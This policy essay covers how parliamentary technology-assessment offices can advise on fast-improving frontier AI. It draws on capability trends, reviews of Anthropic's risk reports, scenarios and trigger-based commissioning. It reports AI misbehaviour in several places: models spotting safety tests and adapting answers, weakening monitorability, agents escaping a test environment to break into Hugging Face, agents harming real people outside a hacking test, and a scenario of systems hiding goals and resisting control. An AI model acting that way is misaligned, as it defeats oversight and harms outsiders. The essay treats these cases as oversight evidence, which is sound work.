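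| Period | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | Growth if doubling takes 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 70 days (TAB's ChatGPT study) | 1.6-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 13 weeks (production of a POSTnote) | 1.8-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 8 months (question to POSTnote) | 4.7-fold | 2-fold |
| 1 year (TAB's fusion study) | 10-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 2 years | 100-fold | 8-fold |

The assumed growth rate makes little difference over a 70-day study, but over two years the projected increase ranges from 8-fold to 100-fold. An office planning a long assessment therefore cannot estimate even roughly how much more capable the models will be when it finishes. Starting from 27 hours, a 100-fold increase would bring the horizon to about 2,700 hours, or around a year and a half of full-time work. This figure extrapolates a trend that may speed up or slow down, and nobody has yet timed people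 on enough tasks of that length to check it.

The length of the study is also a poor guide to the age of its evidence, because Albrecht kept adding material until four weeks before publication. At the current pace, the horizon grows about 1.2-fold in four weeks, compared with 1.6-fold over the whole study. The larger lag builds up after publication, and even a POSTnote that was up to date the day it came out would be tenfold behind a year later. Revising the passages on capabilities would therefore improve accuracy more than cutting two weeks from production.

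### How much weight the doubling time can bear

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human times. METR's main analysis counts only successful human attempts and treats their average as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, which would put two years' growth between about 67-fold and 170-fold. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62. At the current pace, models improve by a factor of 2.3 in about four months. An adviser can therefore be fairly confident that models are improving very fast, but unsure by several months when they reached a particular level.

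The amount of progress behind a tenfold longer horizon also varies. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Legislators would be mistaken to read "100-fold" as "a hundred times as capable".

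The main dispute is about what METR's tasks represent. The original tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and a computer can score the result. Most office work is messier. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's figures with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He puts the leading models' horizon on 1 September at 26.7 hours by a METR-based estimate. He calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which would make the internal figures about 12 and 9 minutes. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend implied.

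The gap is too large to ignore, but Naam gets his METR-based figure by converting scores from a different index, and the companies' staff choose their tasks differently from METR. As Naam discusses, some of the staff's requests may also be impossible. METR has also found that results differ between kinds of work. When it asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

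The figure an office needs depends on what members ask. If they ask whether a model could help a criminal break into a water company's computers, the tasks with checkable answers are more relevant, because a break-in either works or fails and the attacker can try repeatedly. If they ask whether a ministry can hand over its casework to a model, the office needs evidence from casework, where reliability matters more and the frontier may be moving more slowly than the 3.6-month figure implies.

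### Why the rest of a report ages more slowly

Parts of a report can stay current even when the horizon grows 3.2-fold in six months. For example, Albrecht's finding that teachers may not paste exam papers into ChatGPT remains valid unless a legislature or court changes copyright law, and members of parliament would probably notice such a change.

The same is true of much institutional analysis. A description of which ministry supervises a developer, or of what a regulator may demand from it, stays correct until somebody reorganises the ministry or amends the statute. A company's terms of use are less stable, since the company can rewrite them at any time. The amount of electricity used to train GPT-3 will never change, but it becomes less useful as a guide to newer models.

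Better models can still undermine a legal analysis indirectly, when it rests on an assumption about what they do. An adviser who considered only chatbots that answer questions might conclude that existing consumer law was sufficient. Once agents buy things on their owners' behalf, lawyers have to ask who made the contract and who pays for a mistaken order. The adviser's reasoning would still be valid for chatbots, but it would not cover these agents. An office could limit this problem by stating the assumption next to the legal conclusion, so that later readers can check whether the assumption still holds.

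### What access changes

METR's reviews of Anthropic in 2026 show what an expert can learn with different levels of access. backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* describes an earlier project in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models. The companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the published version.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, which METR considered too small and too crudely worded to show much, and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic on the published evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests and the absence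 of any public report of such automation suggested that the model lacked the ability. The additional evidence made METR less worried, so the information a company leaves out is not necessarily alarming.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) supported a different conclusion in their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They examined the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, working only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because its models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They had much less confidence in its safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker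 than outsiders would assume. A parliamentary adviser with only the public version would have had no reason to suspect this.

For the November reviews, METR saw extensive internal data, which gave it much more to work with than a report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. The estimate is quite uncertain, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

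Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR could publish its overall conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made the cuts, and include a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In the companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that accelerates AI research.

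Legislators therefore have METR's conclusion without most of the evidence behind it. The conclusion alone may be enough for a committee deciding whether to question Anthropic's executives, but it is a weak basis for writing a threshold into law, because an adviser cannot tell how the estimate would change under other assumptions. Even full access would not have settled the matter, since METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain.

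Naam calls the cuts irresponsible for a company that says AI will soon double its pace of progress. Anthropic's reason deserves some weight, since publishing details of faster research methods could worsen a race between developers. But that is a much weaker reason not to show the evidence in confidence to a few people who advise a legislature.

Anthropic had agreed to the terms of all this access. It could have vetoed the October review, but it asked for no redactions and METR kept its conclusions. An office citing such a review should tell members who chose the reviewer and who could block publication, as it would for a drug study funded by the manufacturer.

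### What tests can miss

A capability test gives stronger evidence that a model can do something than that it can't. If a model fails, the testers may have given it the wrong tools or too little computing time, and someone else may succeed with the same model a month later. An office should therefore avoid shortening "the model could not do this in our tests" to "the model cannot do this".

A model may also recognise that its behaviour is being tested. If it then gives the answers that testers want to see, the results are a poor guide to what it will do for real users. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI's newer models can often tell when they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude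 Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends. A model that considers this possibility does not necessarily change its behaviour, but if it is almost always suspicious, testers find it hard to learn how it behaves when it is not.

Developers and testers also watch what models do in use, and this too is getting harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* how AISI tracked the properties that let one AI system catch another misbehaving, for instance by reading the reasoning the other writes out before it acts. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

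If tests before release become less informative about behaviour, the information lag grows, because legislators have to rely more on evidence from internal and public deployment, which arrives later. Running more tests would not fully make up for this if the model identifies each one as a likely test.

Government testing can also pause. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people outside the test. It paused its highest-risk tests of this kind and could not resume most of the work until around the start of October (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Parliamentary advisers expecting new results during those weeks would have had to use older ones.

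### What POST and TAB can obtain

Neither POST nor TAB has a legal right to confidential information about a model, so a developer can refuse their requests. The European Commission can demand documents under the AI Act, but it must protect trade secrets and has no duty to share what it receives with a national parliament's advisers.

A House of Commons select committee can send for witnesses and papers, but in practice this power works poorly against people abroad. In November 2018 a committee investigating disinformation made the founder of an American software company, who was visiting London, hand over internal Facebook documents. But Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stayed in the United States and declined to give evidence. The leading frontier developers are also American or Chinese, so a British committee would depend heavily on their goodwill or on their staff in London.

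Ordinary committees of the Bundestag can require a federal minister to attend but cannot compel a company to testify. To do that, the Bundestag needs a committee of inquiry, which can summon witnesses and take evidence much as a criminal court does. A quarter of the Bundestag's members can force it to set one up. Such a committee is meant to find out what went wrong, and is far too slow and political to keep up with new models.

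Experts are an easier route. TAB could commission a report from an organisation that has tested frontier models, and POST could interview its staff or ask them to review a draft. People who have signed a confidentiality agreement cannot reveal what they saw, but they may be able to say which of their public conclusions depend on it, as METR does. An adviser can also ask when they tested a model, whether it was the version the public uses, and what they asked to see but were not shown. An office could use the answers to describe the quality of evidence whose contents it cannot report.

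AISI probably knows more about unreleased models than anyone else in the British state. But it belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Parliament is supposed to scrutinise. AISI's specialists could correct technical errors in drafts that POST sends the department for comment, but they don't have to show POST the results that developers gave them in confidence. The American GAO is better placed because it has a statutory right to see federal agencies' records.

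A right to confidential information would also fit badly with how the two offices work, because a secret test result could not go into a public report. An adviser could present it to a committee in private, but members could not quote it in a debate, and other experts could not check it for mistakes the way the Max Planck Institute's physicists checked TAB's fusion study.

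## Which questions can an office answer before capabilities are clear?

A committee can get reliable advice about a frontier model without confidential test results if the answers to its questions don't depend on them. An adviser can identify such questions by checking whether the answer would change if the next model turned out far better or far worse than expected. Statutes determine who must report an accident involving an AI agent, so that answer would stay the same. Whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon depends on its abilities, but an adviser can work out beforehand what parliament should do if it could. Nobody can say how many jobs AI will replace by 2030 without guessing how good the models will become and how fast employers will adopt them, so an adviser should give a range.

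### Sorting the questions

| Subject | Example for frontier AI | Answer possible now |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in the law | Does any statute cover a model that only its developer's staff use? | Definite |
| Reporting duties | Whom must a developer tell if its agents break into another company's computers, and how soon? | Definite |
| Access to information | Which public body may see test results before a release? | Definite |
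| Liability | Who pays if an agent orders the wrong goods? | Definite on the current rules, less so on how courts will apply them |
| The state's ability to respond | Which minister could have a release delayed, and on whose advice? | Definite |
| Misuse by a given route | What should parliament do if a model helps untrained people towards a biological weapon? | Conditional |
| Date and size of effects | How many office jobs will AI replace by 2030? | A range |

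An adviser can learn a lot about the state's ability to respond to frontier AI without knowing anything about the models. For example, in January 2026 a member of the House of Commons asked in a written question whether the government had set thresholds for dangerous weapons-related capabilities in frontier AI. Twelve days later, the minister for AI replied that a combination of the Home Office, the Foreign Office, the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence managed these risks, including defining thresholds (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). His own department, which contains AISI, does not set thresholds in areas that belong to other departments. He did not say whether any thresholds existed. An adviser could then ask whether any of the four departments had set one, which of them would lead, and what would happen if AISI told them that a model had crossed it.

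*AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the American government had asked for time to assess its capabilities. The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to two models because of concerns about hacking. POST or TAB could also find out now whether British or German ministers have the legal power to require such a delay or would have to rely on a foreign company's goodwill.

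Members' questions often combine several subjects. A member who asks whether AI will replace the country's call-centre workers may also want to know what employers owe the staff they dismiss, which an employment lawyer can answer today. The member may also want to know when the government should pay for retraining, and an adviser could make that depend on the results of trials at large employers. The office needs to give a range only for the number of jobs lost. If it waited for a good forecast before answering any of these questions, it would withhold advice that members could already use.

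An office could also make the opposite mistake and neglect questions that depend on unknown capabilities, which include some of the most important ones. Questions it can answer definitely are safer for its reputation, so it might write a great deal about reporting forms and very little about whether parliament should restrict the most dangerous models.

### Building conditional advice

An office can deal with such questions without making a forecast by giving conditional advice, which recommends a measure if a sign reaches a set threshold. People outside the developer must be able to observe the sign, or the law must require the developer to report it. Officials must already have prepared the measure, with a draft text, a budget and someone responsible. The advice also needs a review date, so that somebody checks the sign even when nothing seems to have happened.

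Developers already make plans of this kind for themselves. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents on how they would manage risks as their models became more capable, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey that more than 100 experts helped to prepare. If parliament sets the threshold, a company cannot change it under commercial pressure.

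Biological weapons are a hard test for this method, because legislators want to act before anyone has succeeded in using AI to develop them. Bengio and colleagues write that general-purpose systems can provide information about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. It is difficult to judge how far material obstacles still hold people back. Advice that dealt only with chatbots would also miss specialised tools for biologists. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the same survey, reports that 23 per cent of the highest-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse.

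An office could present conditional advice on this subject as follows. The thresholds and dates are invented.

| Observable sign | Threshold | Prepared measure | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' published safety reports | Two developers cannot rule out meaningful help to novices | Companies that make DNA to order must check orders and customers; developers must let AISI test models before release | After six months |
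| Government trials with harmless stand-in tasks | Novices using the model succeed at least five percentage points more often than novices using a search engine | Only vetted users get the relevant functions; the developer may not publish the weights | After three months, and for each major new model |
| Later trials of the same kind | The difference stays below five points twice in a row | Restrictions end unless parliament renews them | After a year |

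Developers' statements in 2025 met the threshold in the first row, so under this advice the checks on DNA orders and the duty to allow testing would be due now. Checks on DNA orders would also hinder people who try to cause harm without AI, so the case for them is good even if the models turn out to add little to the risk.

A trial may not settle whether a model has crossed the five-point threshold. Suppose testers recruit 200 novices and give half the model and half a search engine. Ten people succeed with the search engine and 20 with the model, a difference of ten percentage points. With groups this small, the 95 per cent confidence interval, the usual margin for chance, runs from about 0 to about 20 points, so the model may make no difference or may help twice as much as it did in the trial.

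Parliament would then have to decide how to act on an uncertain result. If it restricts the model only when the whole interval lies above five points, it does nothing after this trial. If it restricts the model unless the whole interval lies below five, it acts. With 800 novices and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 5 to 15 points and just satisfy the first rule, but recruiting and supervising them might take longer than the time between two model releases. The choice between the rules is political. POST could set out the consequences of each without recommending either, and TAB could offer both as options.

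A threshold also eases the secrecy problem, because AISI could announce whether a model had crossed it without publishing the tasks or the model's answers. Members would have to trust AISI's judgement, but they could quote the result in a debate.

Conditional advice fails if the sign it depends on appears only after the damage is permanent. Developers cannot recall published model weights, so testing has to come before publication. A duty to allow that testing therefore has to be in force before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous.

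### Several futures instead of one forecast

An office has to work with a wide range of possibilities for when AI's effects will occur and how large they will be. Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically, for instance if AI systems start speeding up AI research. An adviser can describe several such futures and ask how a proposed policy would work in each.

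The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) provides scenarios for government departments. The team developed its first set in 2023, published it in April 2025 and replaced it in June 2026. For the first set, the team consulted over 70 experts and chose five factors that were both important and highly uncertain: AI's capability, who owns and can use it, its safety, how widely people use it, and geopolitics. It defined two plausible extremes for each factor in 2030, which gave 32 combinations. The team then checked every pair of outcomes and removed combinations containing outcomes that were incompatible. Experts voted on the remaining 13 and kept the five they found most diverse and informative.

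The team used the same approach for the revision, which also has five scenarios.

| Scenario | AI capability by 2030 | Economy and work | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Minimal growth from AI; job losses confined to certain roles and sectors | Defences contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | As in Slow Burn, but models with public weights have nearly caught up with the best | Modest growth; considerable job losses | Widespread malicious use |
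| Augmented Growth | Equal to most people at most cognitive tasks | A boom with many new roles; people stay involved in most tasks | International standards keep systems mostly secure |
| Transformation Economy | As in Augmented Growth | Widespread job losses; most profits go abroad | Systems are generally safe |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Substantial growth; widespread job losses | Systems hide their goals and resist control |

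In the revision, the team separated job losses from adoption, because people can use AI widely without losing their jobs to it, so there are now six uncertain factors. The team also moved limits on data and computing power into the capability factor, rewrote all the evidence, and added Augmented Growth, which has new themes, to balance risks with opportunities. Even the lowest capability score now means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026.

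The scenarios leave out any action by the British government, so that officials can add their own policy and see what happens. A power to order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model could work in Transformation Economy, if the foreign companies comply, but in Open Frontier many people already have comparable models on their own computers. Checks on DNA orders would be useful in all five scenarios. A retraining fund large enough for Slow Burn would run out quickly in Transformation Economy, so parliament might let the budget rise automatically with unemployment among office workers. An office can reach conclusions like these without deciding which scenario is most likely, and the Government Office for Science does not estimate the likelihoods.

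The team does not say how probable each of the five scenarios is. A fund that copes with all of them may be very expensive, and a finance minister will reasonably ask how likely the worst ones are. Officials may also treat the five as a complete list, although the team warns that the real future will probably mix elements of several.

### The record of AI forecasts

Recent experience shows the danger of giving members a single expected path, though they may prefer one because it is easier to plan for. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts of AI with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Mostly, only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic,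 and a reader who took their "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have been quite accurate.

Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and 97 per cent in 2030. AI reached 94 per cent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. An office that had given a science committee the survey median as the expected date would have been wrong by nearly three decades.

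Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effects on employment or national income by now, and Todd agrees that there have been none. An office might therefore expect social changes to lag well behind improvements in test scores, though Todd also reports that superforecasters underestimated the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Todd was scoring his own forecasts as well as other people's, and all the results come from the same short period. He attributes many of his errors to assuming, after progress sped up in 2024, that it would settle about halfway between the old pace and the new one, when in fact the new pace continued. The many failed forecasts may therefore reflect one mistake, and an office that responded by always choosing the fastest forecast could go wrong as soon as the trend changed. Giving a wide range and a review date is safer. Todd had put the chance of AI solving a major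 open problem by December 2027 at 7 per cent, and even that low estimate would have given a committee reason to do some preparation.

Scenarios can also go out of date. In both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI in 2030 still has a limited ability to produce new insights. OpenAI published its Millennium solution three months after the Government Office for Science published the scenarios, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. These results don't refute either scenario, because both allow AI to surpass experts in fields where people can verify the answer, and mathematicians can check a proof. But the lower end of the range probably needs raising again, and three years between revisions now looks far too long.

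Offices can at least obtain forecasts more cheaply than before. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Scott Alexander (2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions. Hiring a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. Alexander lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges, and legislators ask many of these, such as how a reporting duty would affect the number of serious accidents. Forecasts on such questions are hard to score because nobody sees what would have happened if parliament had decided differently.

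### Treating an imagined future as real

In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) raised an objection that applies to all this work on possible futures. He was writing about the ethics of nanotechnology, whose enthusiasts promised longer lives and enhanced minds. A typical argument began with a possibility ("if it becomes possible to extend life indefinitely") and moved to a consequence that demanded attention now ("then whoever opposes the research is complicit in murder"). By the second half of the sentence, an improbable future was being treated as inevitable. Nordmann considered this intellectually dishonest and also wasteful, because people's ethical concern is limited and imagined problems draw it away from present ones.

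One of Nordmann's examples was machine intelligence. Some futurologists argued that if machines came to act more independently, criminal law would have to hold them responsible. Nordmann also criticised the philosopher Nick Bostrom for writing that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI rested on a big assumption, and that people should therefore consider the alternative. Nordmann thought this argument treated uncertainty as a reason for concern and shifted the burden of proof onto the sceptics.

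Bostrom's side of this exchange has held up better. The British government now asks officials to test policies against a future in which AI outperforms experts at virtually every cognitive task by 2030. Nordmann also criticised a workshop's projection that paralysed patients might communicate through a brain-computer interface at the speed of natural speech by 2020. In 2023 implants let patients communicate at roughly half that speed, so the projection was too optimistic but closer than he expected.

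His warning about the form of the argument still applies. He accepted some conditional statements, such as that the Netherlands will be submerged within decades if global warming continues on its current trend. That statement leads people to ask whether the trend is real and whether they can stop it. Conditional advice on biological weapons can pass the same test if someone runs the trials. It would fail if a committee spent its hearing on life after an AI-assisted epidemic and never asked whether today's models help novices at all.

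Armin Grunwald, a philosopher who became director of TAB in 2002, responded to Nordmann's criticism, which, if correct, would mean that large parts of nanoethics were misguided. He argued that people make claims about the future in the present, so TA can examine those claims now. A vision of the future may win research money or calm voters whether or not it ever comes true. An assessor can separate the established knowledge in a claim from its assumptions, and identify the values it depends on and who benefits if others believe it. Grunwald wanted to call this work explorative philosophy rather than speculative ethics. Their positions are closer than the dispute suggests, since Nordmann also thought people should ask why they ought to accept a given technological promise today.

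An office could apply Grunwald's approach to *AI Scenarios 2030* itself. *AI Scenarios 2030* lists as a key finding that development of frontier AI will probably stay in the hands of a few large companies, but in its Open Frontier scenario many companies and countries compete at the frontier. It also finds that AI will become the main source of Britain's continued productivity growth, but in its Slow Burn scenario AI adds very little to the economy. The findings therefore imply that some scenarios are more likely than others, even though estimating likelihood was outside the project's scope. A POST adviser could ask the team what evidence supports these expectations, and members could put the same question to a minister who cited them in a budget debate.

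Examining a claim does not show whether it will come true. In 2025, a careful assessor would have noted that the heads of AI companies profit from high expectations, and might have advised members to discount what they said. Yet by Todd's count, their forecasts were among the most accurate. An office should report a speaker's interests and also check the speaker's forecasting record.

### How much evidence should come before rules?

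Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" much like Collingridge's. Policymakers who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm, but those who act too early may entrench ineffective rules, which can become as hard to change as the technology. Bengio's team makes no policy recommendations, so others have argued about what to do.

Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 colleagues wrote in 2024 that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" if policymakers want to commit heavily. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes this passage and objects that such a standard can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. Developers choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed it but never published an account of the causes. Researchers also study what is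 easy to measure. And a good record proves little about rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth launch.

They add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation. They also criticise five of the 17 signatories for not disclosing ties to companies that AI rules might affect. Those ties are a reason to read the signatories' argument carefully, but they don't show that it is wrong.

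For a TA office, the most useful part of the paper by Casper and colleagues is its distinction between substantive and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do, such as releasing a certain model, while process rules govern how they do it, for instance by requiring them to register models or report accidents. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. They
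 see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because these rules produce the missing evidence.

Voluntary disclosure is a poor substitute for a documentation requirement, partly because lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers that an opponent could later use in court. If every developer had to document its risks, documenting them would no longer put careful companies at a disadvantage.

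In 2025 Bommasani and a larger group of colleagues took a position much closer to this. They too warned about the tobacco industry's tactics, and they wanted governments to speed up the production of evidence by encouraging tests before release, requiring more public disclosure and monitoring harm after deployment. They also wanted legal protection for independent researchers who test models in good faith. They recommended agreeing in advance how to respond to particular evidence, so that people who disagree about when it will appear can still work together. Part of this programme has wider support among researchers. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), policymakers can greatly help research by setting up reporting by frontier developers. Researchers have an interest in this reporting because they would use the data, but legislators need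 the same data.

The remaining disagreement is mainly about costly measures against harms that nobody has observed. Bommasani's group would concentrate on "marginal risk", the risk AI adds to that of existing technology such as search engines. The trial with novices would measure this. In 2024 members of Congress opposed a Californian AI bill, arguing that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. They were right that no such harm had occurred. A year later, developers said they could not rule out their models giving novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Whether that counts as evidence for regulation depends on who has to prove what, which testing cannot settle.

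Casper and colleagues have the better case on registration and incident reports, which cost little and which parliament can easily repeal. But they too readily treat the drawbacks of process rules as negligible. Independent risk assessments cost more than filling in a form, and reports produce knowledge only if someone has time to read and check them, which POST's eight research staff could not do for every frontier model. The demand for stronger evidence is more persuasive when applied to a ban on publishing weights, which would burden researchers and small companies. The risk of permanent harm still counts in favour of a ban, so an office should show members what each standard of proof would lead to.

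Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures, from model registration and security documentation to protection for whistleblowers, and record which of them seven jurisdictions had in place in February 2025. The European Union had nine in full and five in part. Britain had only one, a government institute that studies AI risks. POST could update the British column within weeks, because the entries depend on public statutes and official guidance.

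## When should a legislature commission assessments of training and of deployment?

POST could update its account of Britain's AI rules within weeks, but someone has to request the update first. Requests to technology assessment offices often come once a subject is in the news, as the Bundestag's did ten weeks after ChatGPT's release. A committee can do better by agreeing in advance on what will trigger a study. It can choose from four rules, which work differently for training and deployment.

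### Four rules

| Rule | What the legislature needs to know | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a stage begins | When a training run, a release or a contract is due | One study, plus a duty on somebody to give notice | Nobody outside the developer knows the date |
| At fixed intervals | Nothing in advance | Steady staff time, even in quiet periods | Something important happens just after publication |
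| After a commissioning trigger | That the event has happened | Little at first, then urgent work | Disclosure comes late, or events outnumber the staff |
| Backwards from a dated decision | The date, and how long a study really takes | The study, plus spare time in the schedule | The date moves, or the subject never has one |

Commissioning an assessment before training or deployment begins gives advisers the most time to work while plans are still easy to change. But parliament needs notice to do this, and developers do not usually announce that they are about to train a model. Ministries do know when they are about to sign a contract, so early commissioning is easier for the state's own use of AI.

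A legislature that commissions assessments at fixed intervals needs no notice of training or deployment. TAB already works this way on infrastructure. Its Resilience Radar examines three systems in each cycle, most recently education and research, health, and water, and the rapporteurs have agreed the programme up to 2028. Longer intervals leave members with older evidence. If an office publishes every *T* months and its evidence is *d* months old at publication, a member who opens the latest edition on a random day reads evidence that is on average *d* + *T*/2 months old. With *d* at one month, the average is seven months for a yearly edition and two and a half for a quarterly one. Publishing quarterly may take four times the work, though, and most of the law will not have changed between editions.

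Scheduling an assessment backwards from a decision gives the office a deadline and a known reader, but the date can move. Many of the European Union's duties for high-risk AI were to begin on 2 August 2026, until an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027. A study timed for August would have been 16 months early. This approach also doesn't help with subjects that have no decision date, such as an unannounced training run.

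Triggers are the most attractive rule for a technology that moves this fast, and two events in 2026 show how they might have worked.

### April 2026: a model held back

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of a leap in its hacking ability. The company gave access to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. A committee could well have chosen such a decision as the trigger for an assessment, because it is public and members need no technical knowledge to recognise it.

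The trigger would have left very little time for a study. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, for general use. Even if a committee had ordered a study on 1 April and it had taken ten weeks, as TAB's study of ChatGPT did, it would have arrived on 10 June, the day after the release.

Members wanted answers sooner than that. In January one asked what the British government could do to delay or prohibit the release of a model that AISI considered a serious weapons risk. Narayan, the minister for AI, pointed to laws for particular sectors, such as one that can keep risky suppliers out of public contracts, but named no power to stop a release. On 21 April a member asked about requiring independent safety assessments before anyone develops AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan replied a week later that the law should regulate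 the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use, and that AISI had tested more than 30 models.

After January's answer, POST could have written an account of the government's powers and kept it ready. When Anthropic made its announcement, the office would have needed to add only a page or two about the model, and an adviser can write that much in a week. This two-stage approach is an inference from the dates, and no office has shown that it works.

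The added pages would have relied mainly on Anthropic's own account, because the research group Epoch AI did not publish its outside review until June. Epoch AI found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice. A trigger like this also lets the developer determine when a study starts. A company may hold a model back partly for publicity, and a less careful company may release an equally capable model without comment, and then no study starts. A second trigger, such as AISI measuring a capability above an agreed level, would make the timing less dependent on developers.

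### July 2026: agents outside a test

In July, several OpenAI agents left a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. On 4 September, at least five weeks later, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked what reporting requirements covered such incidents, whether he thought them adequate, and whether developers' voluntary commitments were still sufficient. She also asked about a conflict of interest at ARIA, the state agency for high-risk research, and requested a reply by 18 September.

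The science minister replied that day but addressed only ARIA, writing that Narayan would respond separately on AI safety (McDonald, 2026). No such response had been found by early December.

The closest to an answer is a written statement of 7 September, *Artificial intelligence update*, in which Narayan (2026) told members that the summer's incidents had all arisen in testing or development environments, and that existing good practice and comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them. The government had committed £115 million to two programmes, one on biosecurity and one to build a capability to respond to incidents with AI agents. He did not list the reporting duties on developers or judge whether voluntary commitments were enough. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote to another committee that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions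 under consideration".

That other committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, got further by questioning the companies itself. *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) announced the invitations on 22 September and listed possible questions on compulsory testing and incident reporting. On 13 October the committee heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then the four developers, then AISI and senior officials (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), came out on 18 November, 36 days after the hearing, though the committee had been taking evidence on AI and work since at least April.

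An agreed trigger could have given members a study in time to question OpenAI at the hearing. If news of the incident was out by the end of July, a ten-week study ordered on 31 July would have been ready on 9 October, four days before the hearing. The same study ordered five weeks later, on 4 September, when Onwurah wrote her letter, would have been ready on 13 November, after the hearing and three days after the order to print the committee's report.

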